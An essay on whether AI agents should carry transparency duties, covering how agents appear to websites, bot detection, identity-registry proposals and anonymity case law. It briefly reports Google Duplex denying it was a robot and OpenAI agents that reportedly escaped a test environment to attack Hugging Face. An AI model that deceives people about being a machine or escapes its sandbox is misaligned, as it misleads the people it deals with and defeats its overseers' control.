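# Should AI agents carry transparency duties that people do not?

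## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what others can see of it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. People use agents to compare prices, fill in forms and manage accounts, mostly on websites designed for human visitors. Website owners, engineers and civil-liberties groups disagree about whether an agent should have to disclose that it is software, which software it is, and who is responsible for it.

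*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A language model that can open a browser, plan a holiday and pay for it has much more agency than a program that labels photographs. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which such an agent works. The model receives the user's instruction and a screenshot of the current web page, the page's underlying code, or both. It picks one next step, such as clicking the search button. Ordinary browser-automation software performs the click, the page changes, and the model receives the new page. The loop repeats until the task ends or the agent gets stuck.

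Several parties surround the agent. The user is the person whose instructions it carries out. The provider is the company that supplies the agent or runs the model behind it. The operator is the person or organisation answerable for running it. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, which may be a website, a shop, a public office, a person or another agent. (Usage varies: Chan and colleagues write "deployer" for roughly the provider, and keep "provider" for whoever maintains the website or tool at the other end.)

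The operator can be hard to identify because different parties can fill the role. Someone who uses ChatGPT's agent to shop is a user, and OpenAI, which supplies the agent and runs it on its own systems, would most naturally count as both provider and operator. Someone who downloads Browser Use, an open-source agent program, and runs it on a laptop is both user and operator, even if a company supplies the model. A travel agency that builds a booking assistant on another firm's model would be the operator, with its customer as the user and the model company as the provider. An airline that receives a booking request from an agent usually can't tell which of these arrangements applies.

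### A booking made in the user's own browser

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find and book a return flight from Boston to Lisbon in May for under $700. Current agents can handle tasks like this. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a mock flight-booking site with features such as date pickers and drop-down menus, and tested seven agents on it. All seven completed the booking, typically within three minutes, though Skyvern took up to ten.

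An airline's web server learns about a visitor mainly from the requests that the visitor's browser sends. Each request comes from a network address (the IP address), which the server needs in order to send the page back, and carries short lines of text called headers. One header may hold a cookie, a code the site gave the browser earlier to mark it as logged in to a particular account. Another holds the user-agent string, in which the software identifies itself, for instance as version 142 of Chrome on a Mac. The program that sends the request writes this string, so whoever controls the program can put anything there. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that found large numbers of simple automated programs posing as ordinary browsers in this way.

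Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, is a good example of an agent that works on the user's side. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, described how Comet works in a brief supporting Perplexity in a lawsuit that Amazon brought over the browser. Although the brief takes Perplexity's side, its description cites the court record. Comet has three parts: a conventional browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers that determine the next step.

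When the user types the instruction, the assistant passes it to Perplexity. The airline receives nothing until the browser requests its home page. The airline's server then gets the address of the user's home connection and a user-agent string. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found that the strings from Comet and a similar browser were effectively the same as Chrome's. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, found no technical means by which Comet identifies itself.

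Next the assistant fills in the dates, and the browser sends the search and receives a list of fares. The assistant analyses the list and may send some of it to Perplexity's servers, which determine the next action but never contact the airline's site directly. Perplexity can therefore learn a lot about the booking without the airline learning anything about Perplexity.

Logging in gives the airline more information about the user but none about the agent. If the user signed in last month, the browser probably still has the cookie and sends it, so the airline recognises a customer. If not, the browser handles the password, which stays on the user's device and is not sent to Perplexity. At the checkout the airline gets a passenger's name and a card number, as it would from anyone. By then it may know exactly who is flying, but nothing in the address, the login or the user-agent string indicates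 that a model picked the flight.

### The same booking made from a data centre

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists finding flights among the example tasks for ChatGPT's cloud browser. The user types the same instruction, but ChatGPT carries it out in a browser on a virtual computer in a data centre, separate from the user's own tabs, cookies and passwords. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that the work continues even if the user switches the laptop off.

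This time the airline's server gets a data-centre address, which sets the visitor apart from most customers. The user-agent string may also help. Agents that run on Google's servers include the name "Google-Agent" in theirs, and Google publishes the ranges of addresses they use. ChatGPT's agent has been less straightforward. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, sent it to a test page and logged the request. The user-agent string named Chrome on a Mac, while another header gave the operating system as Linux. He first took this for dishonesty, but then noticed a header naming chatgpt.com, with a cryptographic signature that a site can check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* confirms that the newer cloud browser signs its requests too.

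The cloud browser starts without the user's cookies, so before login the airline can tell at most that a ChatGPT user wants to go to Lisbon. When the site requires a password, ChatGPT pauses and shows the user a secure form, and whatever the user types goes to the cloud browser without passing through the model. After that, the airline can identify the customer, but the connection comes from an unfamiliar IP address. The user gains some privacy in this respect, because the airline never receives their home IP address.

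A single company's agents can look different to the websites they visit. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* distinguishes the cloud browser from a browser inside the desktop app, which keeps its own cookies, and from an extension that works in the user's own Chrome with whatever logins are already there. ChatGPT decides when to use the cloud browser, so the user needn't select it. The same instruction to ChatGPT might therefore produce a visit to the airline's site that seems to come from a customer at home or from a machine in a data centre.

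### What behaviour gives away

An airline that wants to know more can put a script on its pages to log typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Wang and colleagues did this on their mock sites, with 1,000 runs for each agent and 546 by student volunteers. The students' pointers wandered across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the spot and clicked. Some agents pasted their text in, and others typed with gaps of a few thousandths of a second between keys. (ChatGPT's agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.)

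A classifier trained on these habits could tell agents from people, and one agent from another, almost perfectly. Kang and colleagues tested six agents, also used details of the network connection, and reached 100% accuracy.

Both results come from controlled settings, and I'd expect a real airline to do worse — 

the first classifier stumbled as soon as the task changed. When Wang and colleagues trained it on shopping and forum tasks and then tested it on flight booking, its F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.999 to 0.63. Adding technical details of the browser brought the score back up to 0.97, though those details largely reflected the machines used in the test and may flatter the result. A widely used commercial defence did worse still: the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, fully blocked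 one agent of the seven. That one, Manus, appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it probably got caught because it identifies itself.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify only the product, so the airline could learn that the visitor is Skyvern but not who is using it.

### Sub-agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts, or calls on, to do part of the work. For the trip to Lisbon, the main agent might start one sub-agent for each of five airlines and a sixth to look for hotels. One question to a research agent can set off something like 20 searches, according to Sandi Besen of IBM Research in IBM's *The web's top user?*

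Chan and colleagues describe agents that call copies of themselves, or that train or program new ones. Each additional agent can also malfunction, be compromised by an attacker or drift from what the user wanted. Anyone stopping the main agent may need to stop its sub-agents too, but in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had created one.

Sub-agents also put more steps between an act and the person behind it. When Comet clicks a button, the click comes from the user's own computer and one agent chose it. A sub-agent gets its instructions from another program, perhaps on the servers of a firm the user has never heard of, and those instructions may contain only a route, a date and a price limit. If it books the wrong flight twelve times, anyone looking for the person who started the task has to trace the instructions back through every program in the chain,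 and one program without records is enough to end the search.

It is also unclear what an agent's name would refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Engineers there discussed how loosely their field has distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. Thousands of copies of the same agent may be running at once for thousands of users, so the product's name doesn't identify any one of them. Flanagan also doubts that everyone in a transaction needs to know the whole chain of delegation. An airline might need to know that a sub-agent has permission to spend $700 without needing to know who gave it.

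### How much of the web's traffic comes from agents

AI agents account for less web traffic than the headlines suggest. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of the requests for web pages that Cloudflare saw in June 2026, but "bot" covers any automated program. Much of that traffic comes from crawlers, which copy pages in bulk for search engines or for training AI models. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) attributes 52% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network to AI training.

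PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* reports that HUMAN Security attributed 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025 to agents, 74% to training crawlers and 24% to scrapers that fetch pages in real time. AI-driven traffic is only part of automated traffic, which makes up about half of all the traffic the company observes, so by these figures agents produced less than 1% of all web traffic. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, Stu Solomon of HUMAN put agents at about 2% of online traffic. That conflicts with the lower figure, most likely because he rounded the 1.7% and left out "AI-driven".

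Agent traffic nevertheless grew 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold, from a tiny base, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports a further 27% rise in August 2026 alone. Travel sites received 16.3% of agent traffic. Agents mostly browsed, with 80% of their activity on product and search pages and 2.1% on checkout and payment.

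All of these counts miss any agent that passes for a person, and they cover only the sites that each company serves. About two-thirds of the agent traffic that HUMAN did identify in August came from Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome and OpenAI's since-discontinued Atlas browser, all of which run on the user's own machine. Most of the agent traffic it can detect therefore reaches websites from the user's own IP address, under the user's own login and with a user-agent string much like any other browser's.

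A person who books a flight themselves shows the airline those same things, and the airline asks for nothing more until it needs a name for the ticket. Should an agent that books the flight have to show more than its user would?

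## Four duties that "transparency" can mean

The answer depends on what the agent would have to show, and to whom. After the engineers' meeting, Flanagan asked why anyone wants to identify AI agents. An airline's staff and customers would give her different answers. Someone answering the booking line may only want to know whether the caller is a person. The web team may want to block one agent that keeps reloading the fares page, without blocking thousands of others that run the same software. The fraud department wants the name of whoever sent the agent. A customer who finds two tickets to Lisbon on her card statement wants to see which of them she asked for.

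"Transparency" can mean any of four duties. Each falls on the people who run or supply the agent, though for brevity this section describes them as the agent's duties.

### What each duty reveals

The *disclosure duty* requires an AI agent to say that it is a machine, either at the start of an exchange or when asked. The other party learns only that fact. Bot-disclosure statutes impose versions of this duty.

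The *identification duty* is the duty to carry a stable identifier that tells one agent from another. The counterparty normally sees it with each request, and a public register could let anyone look it up. Chan and colleagues use "identifier" broadly enough to include a mark showing only that some agent took part, but that is only disclosure. The signature on ChatGPT's requests is more specific, but it wouldn't let the web team block one running copy and admit the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers specific enough for that, so that investigators can tell apart even otherwise identical sub-agents.

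The *traceability duty* requires that someone with the right to ask can link an agent to its operator. The agent doesn't have to disclose anything while it works. The operator's name is disclosed later, usually to a court, a regulator or the police, and usually because something has gone wrong.

A Chinese national system shows how far a designer can separate this duty from the others. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for the bodies that built it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. A person proves their identity once and then links each agent to it. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents are theirs. The State Information Center, a separate government agency, can match each agent to a reference number but doesn't know whose number it is. Shops and websites see only a pseudonym, an identifier that doesn't reveal a name by itself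 but may lead to one in a file held elsewhere. An investigator who wants the name has to compel both agencies.

The separation is organisational and not mathematically enforced, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. He and his colleagues openly acknowledge this, but argue that the two demands at least leave records in two places. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026 and reported no results from actual use.

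Estonia's government has drafted a simpler plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that a person could register an "agent code" in a shared register, where the authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. At first, each person could register one agent. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent back 11 pages of criticism, and no ministry approved the draft by the deadline. Arne Ansper, a manager at the company, said that registration doesn't make an agent secure unless the agent can also prove its identity and sign as reliably as a person with an ID card. This matters for traceability because police who traced a copied code would find the wrong person.

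The *record-keeping duty* is to keep logs of what the agent did and on whose authority. The operator, the provider or the website may hold the logs, and nobody learns anything from them until someone reads them, perhaps the user the same evening or an investigator two years later. Chan and colleagues distinguish logging from live monitoring, in which a provider checks actions as they happen and may block them without storing anything. They also note that some harms take so long to appear that logs would have to outlast the agent to be useful. Business customers often want the opposite, and in 2024 several providers offered them services without logs (Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours).

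### One duty without the others

An operator who labels a social network account "automated" has met the disclosure duty, even if they run it from a rented server under a false name. The label doesn't distinguish the account from other bots. A serial number would, and it would let readers follow the same bot from post to post, but it identifies a person only if someone keeps a record linking the two. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link from an AI's act to a human "thin identity". Its example is an intruder that appears in a network's logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent", which raises the question of whether the victim should blame Anthropic. The log entry doesn't settle this, because anyone might have sent the agent.

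Suppose an agent in the user's own browser posts comments to a forum under a username, and both the other members and the forum's owner take it for a person. The agent is still traceable, because a court could order the forum to hand over the IP address and the internet company to name the subscriber. But those records would show only who pays for the connection. The court would need a log of the agent's actions to find out that software wrote the comments.

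Traceability doesn't require a stable identifier either. A provider could attach a new code to every action and keep a private list of which operator each code belongs to. A website couldn't tell that the same agent had visited twice, and two websites comparing their records couldn't tell that the same agent had visited both. Traceability does require the provider to keep a record, the private list, but the list needn't include what the agent did.

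Logs can also exist without any way to trace the agent to a person. A hobbyist who runs Browser Use on a laptop may have a complete log that nobody else knows to ask for. He and colleagues write that a victim can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant". They conclude that where an agent's acts have legal consequences, only a path to a definite legal person gives accountability legal force. That seems right about lawsuits, but a victim also needs evidence of what the agent did, and, as they acknowledge, the definite person may be a front who lent a name for a fee. Such a path also doesn't help someone who just wants to know whether she is talking to a machine.

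### What the main proposals would require

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale's *The New Laws of Robotics* proposes four laws for the people who build robots, in response to the three laws for robots in a 1942 Isaac Asimov story. Under the fourth, AI systems "must always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)". Issues in Science and Technology's *Humanizing Automation* describes this as a demand for transparency, but that term understates it. Pasquale's wording goes well beyond traceability, since systems would have to show these identities all the time, apparently to everyone.

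His reasons support a narrower duty. He worries about robots that escape their makers' control, and wants some person or entity to be responsible for each of them. In an interview with The Jakarta Post (2019), he objected to robots that are not "attributable to a person or corporation". A name in a sealed file would meet both concerns. Disclosure comes under his separate second law, that AI should not "counterfeit humanity". Under his explanation of the fourth law, creators would also have to build in limits that record whatever influences a system as it changes, and a hacker who disables those limits would take over responsibility for what the system does.

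In Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021), seven Stanford researchers proposed a rule that applies only "on demand". When asked, an autonomous agent would have to produce a cryptographic token, which is data that others can check and can't easily forge. The token would show that the agent is artificial and encode a product identifier. For agents that learn from their surroundings, it would also include a "fingerprint" of their ownership and training history.

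This amounts to disclosure on request, to any person or other agent, plus identification of the product. It is less clear that it provides traceability. The researchers want to help people attribute responsibility, but a fingerprint in computing is usually a short code calculated from a longer record. It lets someone check a record they already have but doesn't give the owner's name. An agent that doesn't learn wouldn't have to provide even a fingerprint. People are also worse at spotting a bot when they aren't looking for one, so those who are most completely fooled are the least likely to ask. The researchers partly acknowledge this weakness of disclosure "on demand", and they leave open whether agents should sometimes identify themselves without being asked.

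The most detailed design comes from Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*. They would give an ID to each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. A saved chat would keep its ID when the user reopens it. The identifier would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance, and they would attach further information to it, which they call attributes. For a first version, they suggest the system card (the provider's published account of how it tested the system and what it found), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

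That list doesn't include the user's name. Chan and colleagues think an ID should perhaps point to the user only when the stakes are high, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure. They also think that perhaps only government authorities should be able to see the user's identity. Their proposal is therefore mainly an identification duty towards the counterparty, with traceability as an option for the authorities.

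They think IDs are most warranted when an agent moves large sums of money or contacts people, and they recommend limited experiments rather than a general requirement. They say agents without an ID should still get access to services, though a service might slow them down. But they also accept that a service could insist on an ID for a large transaction, so it seems an agent without one could use the service but not necessarily for everything.

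The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and government bodies, includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. The principle covers both identification and traceability. Agents would carry unique identifiers that others can verify, along with credentials that state what they may do, expire after a set time, and can't pass from one agent to another. Counterparties could use these to check whom they are dealing with, investigators could use them to attribute an act afterwards, and someone could use them to find and stop a malfunctioning agent. Logs come under a separate principle, auditability. The Singapore Consensus is guidance for firms and lets them decide who may learn the operator's name. It also acknowledges that some systems create, copy and destroy short-lived agents so quickly that lasting credentials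 for each one become unworkable.

### Four agents and their human counterparts

How much a duty adds depends on what a person doing the same thing already reveals.

| AI agent | Person doing the same thing | What others can learn about the person | What a duty on the agent could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone caller | Call-centre worker | A human voice, perhaps a name | That the voice is artificial |
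| News crawler | Reader | An IP address and the name of a browser | Whose software is copying the page, and why |
| Shopping agent | Customer | Name, address and card number | That software placed the order, with the customer's permission |
| Trading sub-agent | Trader | For large traders, identity and accounts, on file with a regulator | Which copy placed the order, and on whose instructions |

Disclosure matters most for the telephone caller. Google's Duplex, which phones businesses to make appointments, drew complaints in 2018 because it said "um" and "uh" like a person. Stanford HAI recounts that Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot when the New York Times tested it the next year. Call-centre workers have never needed a duty to say "I am human", because a voice on the phone used to be enough to show it. A disclosure duty for AI agents would restore that information.

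A duty to disclose does not stop a scammer, who would ignore it. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents, each of which makes scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies running the sub-agents, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But the police could also trace the calls through IP addresses if the telephone company had recorded them, and Chan and colleagues concede that the IDs might only save time in this case. A careful scammer would also choose a provider that doesn't issue IDs.

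A human reader needn't tell a newspaper why she wants an article, but a news crawler would have to under the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), which Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. Many crawlers are too simple to count as AI agents, but current bills cover both. The bill defines a stealth bot as one that visits a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. An honest user-agent string would disclose the bot's identity. To disclose its purpose, the bot would also have to state what will happen to the text, such as whether someone will train a model on it, which goes beyond all four duties. The bill doesn't require the bot to name its user.

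The ban is narrower than the definition. It covers stealth bots that are likely to burden a site, and bots deliberately disguised as human visitors for use with generative AI. Each violation could cost up to $53,000.

New York's legislature passed a similar measure in June, the New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), which would make companies disclose when their bots visit a news organisation's site. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) notes, despite its headline, that the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval.

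When a shopping agent places an order, the shop usually knows who the customer is but lacks proof that the customer authorised the order. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its own chatbot. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which a customer's agent agrees to something and the customer later disowns the agreement. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help, because it reveals nothing about the agent. A record of the agent's instructions would help, and it would protect the customer as much as the shop.

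Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses part of this. According to Warner's office (2026), the bill would create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents and require agents to make clear to other companies' sites that they have valid authorisation. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the registry would list sellers of agent software, so an entry would identify the company and not the shopper. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that he cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment, though a registry of software sellers would not obviously have covered agents still in testing.

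Shops can also put limits on the purchase itself. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises organisations to check an agent's signature and permission where it has them, and also to cap spending, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the order. The caps and confirmations don't depend on the agent's honesty, and they work even when an agent in the customer's own browser looks exactly like the customer, so they are a serious alternative to any disclosure duty in shops.

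The trading sub-agent differs from the other cases because human traders aren't free to act unidentified. Chan and colleagues point out that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, collects identifying information on people who trade above a set threshold, so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. They suggest that agents in financial trading should face monitoring at least as strict. Sub-agents add steps between the trader and the trade. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that share their parent's connection software inherit its link to the owner, so a regulator could find the right person. To work out which of forty sub-agents placed a disastrous order, and what its parent had told it, the regulator would also need an identifier for each copy and a log of the messages between agents.

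### The strong claim and the weak claim

The proposals vary in which agents or acts they cover, when they require disclosure, and who can see what is disclosed. The strong claim is that every agent should show, publicly and at all times, that it is a machine, which agent it is, and who runs it. Pasquale's wording of the fourth law comes close to this. The weak claim is that when an agent does certain consequential things, someone with a lawful demand should be able to find out who runs it and inspect the records. The proposal from Chan and colleagues is nearer to the weak claim, although its IDs would also be visible to the counterparty.

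Someone can accept one part of the strong claim without the rest. The Chinese design could cover every agent in the country while keeping owners' names from the public. The shibboleth rule covers every autonomous agent and lets anyone ask, but the answer may reveal only that the agent is a machine and the name of the product. He and colleagues report that companies selling identity software to businesses already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. This is narrower than the strong claim, since it mostly means that a business should know which agents are running on its own systems and which employee is responsible for them. It doesn't follow that every website the agents visit should know too.

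The two claims also differ in how asymmetric they are. An asymmetric norm binds AI agents but not people who do the same thing. For large trades, the weak claim isn't asymmetric, since it extends to agents a rule that already binds human traders. It becomes asymmetric where people can act without leaving a name that anyone could later recover, as when someone pays cash in a shop or mails an unsigned letter. The strong claim is asymmetric almost everywhere, because people don't have to identify themselves when they do ordinary things like shopping or reading a newspaper.

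## Why people may act unidentified, and whether the reasons cover machines

People can buy a newspaper without giving a name mostly because nobody saw a reason to ask for one. Governments have sometimes tried to make people sign what they write or say who they are. When those rules reached a court, judges had to explain why the freedom to stay unidentified mattered. Their reasons, and those of a few philosophers, are specific enough that we can check whether they also apply to AI agents.

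### The unsigned leaflet

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some had her name on them, and others had only the words "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required such leaflets to show the name and address of whoever was responsible. A school official who favoured the tax warned her about this, but she continued. Months after the tax passed, the same official filed a complaint. The Ohio Elections Commission fined her $100, and according to the FEC, the agency that enforces US campaign finance law, Ohio's supreme court upheld the fine.

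In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature. The majority called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and said that perhaps the best example of the tradition of political anonymity was the secret ballot, which lets people vote as they think without fear of retaliation.

The decision left room for narrower rules. Ohio's law covered both true and false leaflets, whether they came from individuals or organised campaigns, and whether they were handed out months before a vote or on the eve of it. Justice Antonin Scalia (1995), dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, noted that every state except California had some law of this kind. He thought people usually stay anonymous to avoid accountability.

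Withholding a name protects someone only if others need the name to reach them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1999), in *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age*, argued that anonymity matters because it keeps a person out of reach, and that hiding a name fails to do this when a few other details lead to the same person. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020) raises the objection that this is too narrow, because people who have been identified may suffer merely from the effort of staying out of reach. That seems fair, but Nissenbaum's point is more useful for agents, because an agent might carry no name and still lead others to its user.

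The freedom to act unidentified also protects private life. *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation* gives the example of a teenager from a repressive religious community who can talk about his sexuality online because nobody at home will find out. The same freedom lets strangers answer him cruelly. In *Online Masquerade*, Véliz (2019) proposes pseudonyms as a compromise, so that abusers face some consequences while people with unpopular opinions keep some protection.

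These are reasons to value anonymity. One reason societies could tolerate it is that a person handing out leaflets is physically present, so the school official knew whom to complain about without a signature.

### Where people already have to give a name

In 2000 a sheriff's deputy in Humboldt County, Nevada, responded to a report of an assault and found Larry Hiibel standing beside a truck at the roadside. The deputy asked him eleven times to identify himself, and he refused each time. The deputy arrested him, and a court convicted him for the refusal. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court of Nevada* (2004), upheld the conviction. The vote was 5 to 4, according to EPIC's *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court of Nevada*. (EPIC, a privacy group, had argued that such laws are unconstitutional.)

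Under the ruling, police need a reasonable suspicion of a crime before they can demand a name, and Nevada's law required only a name, not a document. The case also shows how much physical presence matters, since the deputy could arrest Hiibel without knowing who he was.

Banks ask for much more. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites US rules that require a bank to check a new customer's identity well enough to reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. Drivers need a licence, and their cars need a plate linked to a name on file. Large derivatives traders have to identify themselves to a regulator.

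People don't have a general right to act unidentified. McIntyre could hand out unsigned leaflets and still have to prove her identity at a bank. Whether people must identify themselves depends mostly on what they are doing, and when they must, they usually give their name to a bank or an official rather than to the public.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea extended identity checks to ordinary conversation in July 2007, when it began requiring large websites to check who users were before letting them post. The Constitutional Court of Korea, in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2012), traced the rule to incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters revealed people's identities and viciously attacked them. Most sites relied on credit-rating agencies, which checked details such as the user's name and national registration number.

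Sites could still show other readers only a nickname, so this was a traceability duty for people. A site had to keep the identity record until six months after a post was removed, or indefinitely if the post stayed up. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won (very roughly $30,000). The rule covered 35 sites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

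*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) compared abusive posts before and after the rule. On the political forum of a large web portal, where users had nicknames, the share of posts containing swear words from a list of 34 fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71% in the 60 days after. Over the same period a year earlier, the share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. The share of posts with slanderous expressions also fell, from 31% to about 28%. (The published table gives 22.73% for the second figure, but the number of posts in the table implies about 28%, so this is probably a misprint.) On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share of posts with swear words stayed at about 4.7%.

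Swearing on the nickname forum fell by more than a quarter, but the rule probably didn't make individual people more polite. Of 199 users who had sworn in the month before it took effect, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% in the comparison year. The mix of people posting may have changed instead.

Most large Korean sites had also been checking identities at sign-up, so existing members didn't have to do anything new. They were already traceable, and the new rule was mainly a reminder of that. The number of people posting on the nickname forum didn't noticeably fall, though that number doesn't show what they decided not to write.

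The regulator's own figures suggest an even smaller effect. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports that malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007, and that their share fell by only 0.9 percentage points in 2008. *Identifying the Problem* (2009) found the rule relatively ineffective against online libel, but *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) judged it a "partial success" that had kept public support.

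The rule was also easy to avoid. Google refused to check identities on YouTube and turned off uploads and comments for visitors from South Korea, but users changed their country setting and kept posting.

In July 2011 hackers stole the names, mobile numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of two popular sites, Nate and Cyworld. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) reported the next month that the government intended to drop its real-name rule. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argued that the rule had made the breach worse. It's hard to tell by how much, since large sites had collected registration numbers before they had to. But the rule forced well over a hundred websites to keep identity records, which hackers could try to steal from any of them.

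The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. The judges accepted the aim as legitimate but thought the government could achieve it in less intrusive ways. Police could often find the author of an illegal post through the IP address, and websites could remove or block the post. Someone determined to hide could use another person's registration number.

The judges also objected that the rule covered too much. It applied all year round on most major websites, whatever people wrote, and so treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". People who weren't sure what was illegal would probably not post. The rule shut out foreigners without a registration number, while Korean users could move to foreign sites and to social networks that the rule exempted. The judges also mentioned the risk of leaks, but only in general terms.

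The Korean judges also said that anonymous speech should be protected because it lets people without social or political power criticise the majority and the state, and so influence what the government does. This benefits the public as well as the speaker, because other people hear the criticism.

The Constitutional Court of Korea struck down a similar rule for political comments on news sites in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). But Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that the court later narrowly upheld identity checks on message boards that public institutions run.

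### Which reasons apply to an agent, and which to its user

Nobody can sack an AI agent, shun it or frighten it into silence. But if McIntyre had asked an agent to post her leaflet on a neighbourhood forum, she would have had as much to fear from the school official as before. Protection from retaliation is therefore a reason to shield the user, but it gives the agent no claim of its own to stay unidentified.

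The same goes for private life. Mukherjee and Chang consider a reader who wants a book on a stigmatised topic. If she orders it herself, the shop links her search to her account, card and home address. An agent could use its own account, pay with a single-use card and send the book to a parcel locker. The shop would then have little chance of charging her more because of her neighbourhood or guessing her race from past purchases.

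This anonymity is only partial. The card issuer may still know who she is, and Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a device fingerprint or delivery address could identify her. They also point out that if a shop treats her unfairly, she will struggle to prove discrimination because the shop has no record of who she was.

They argue that requiring the agent to be identifiable would defeat the purpose. That depends on what the agent has to reveal. A label such as "shopping agent, sent by an authorised customer" doesn't reveal who the customer is, but it lets the shop refuse her business or insist that she log in. Mukherjee and Chang compare a general demand for identification to the pass laws of the American South before the Civil War, under which free Black people without the right papers could be jailed or sold. Turning away software is far less serious, but the comparison shows that identity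 rules can harm some groups much more than others.

They suggest that providers keep audit trails and release them only when a judge authorises it. This would preserve the reader's privacy from the shop while leaving her traceable, much like the system He and colleagues designed, so protecting users doesn't seem to rule out accountability.

Anonymity as a check on the powerful also serves the user and the public, but only some users have a strong claim to it. A citizen whose agent publishes criticism of a ministry gets the benefit the Korean judges described. A ministry that sends out a thousand agents to praise itself is the kind of powerful body that anonymity is meant to check. However, ordinary anonymity doesn't depend on how powerful someone is, and a minister could also hand out unsigned leaflets.

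An agent has no physical presence by which it could be found, and its user may be asleep in another country. But a person who posts from a laptop isn't physically present either, and the Korean judges thought an IP address was often enough to find such a person. For an agent running in a data centre, the IP address may lead only to the provider, so finding the user would depend on the provider's records.

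### Could an AI system have a privacy claim of its own?

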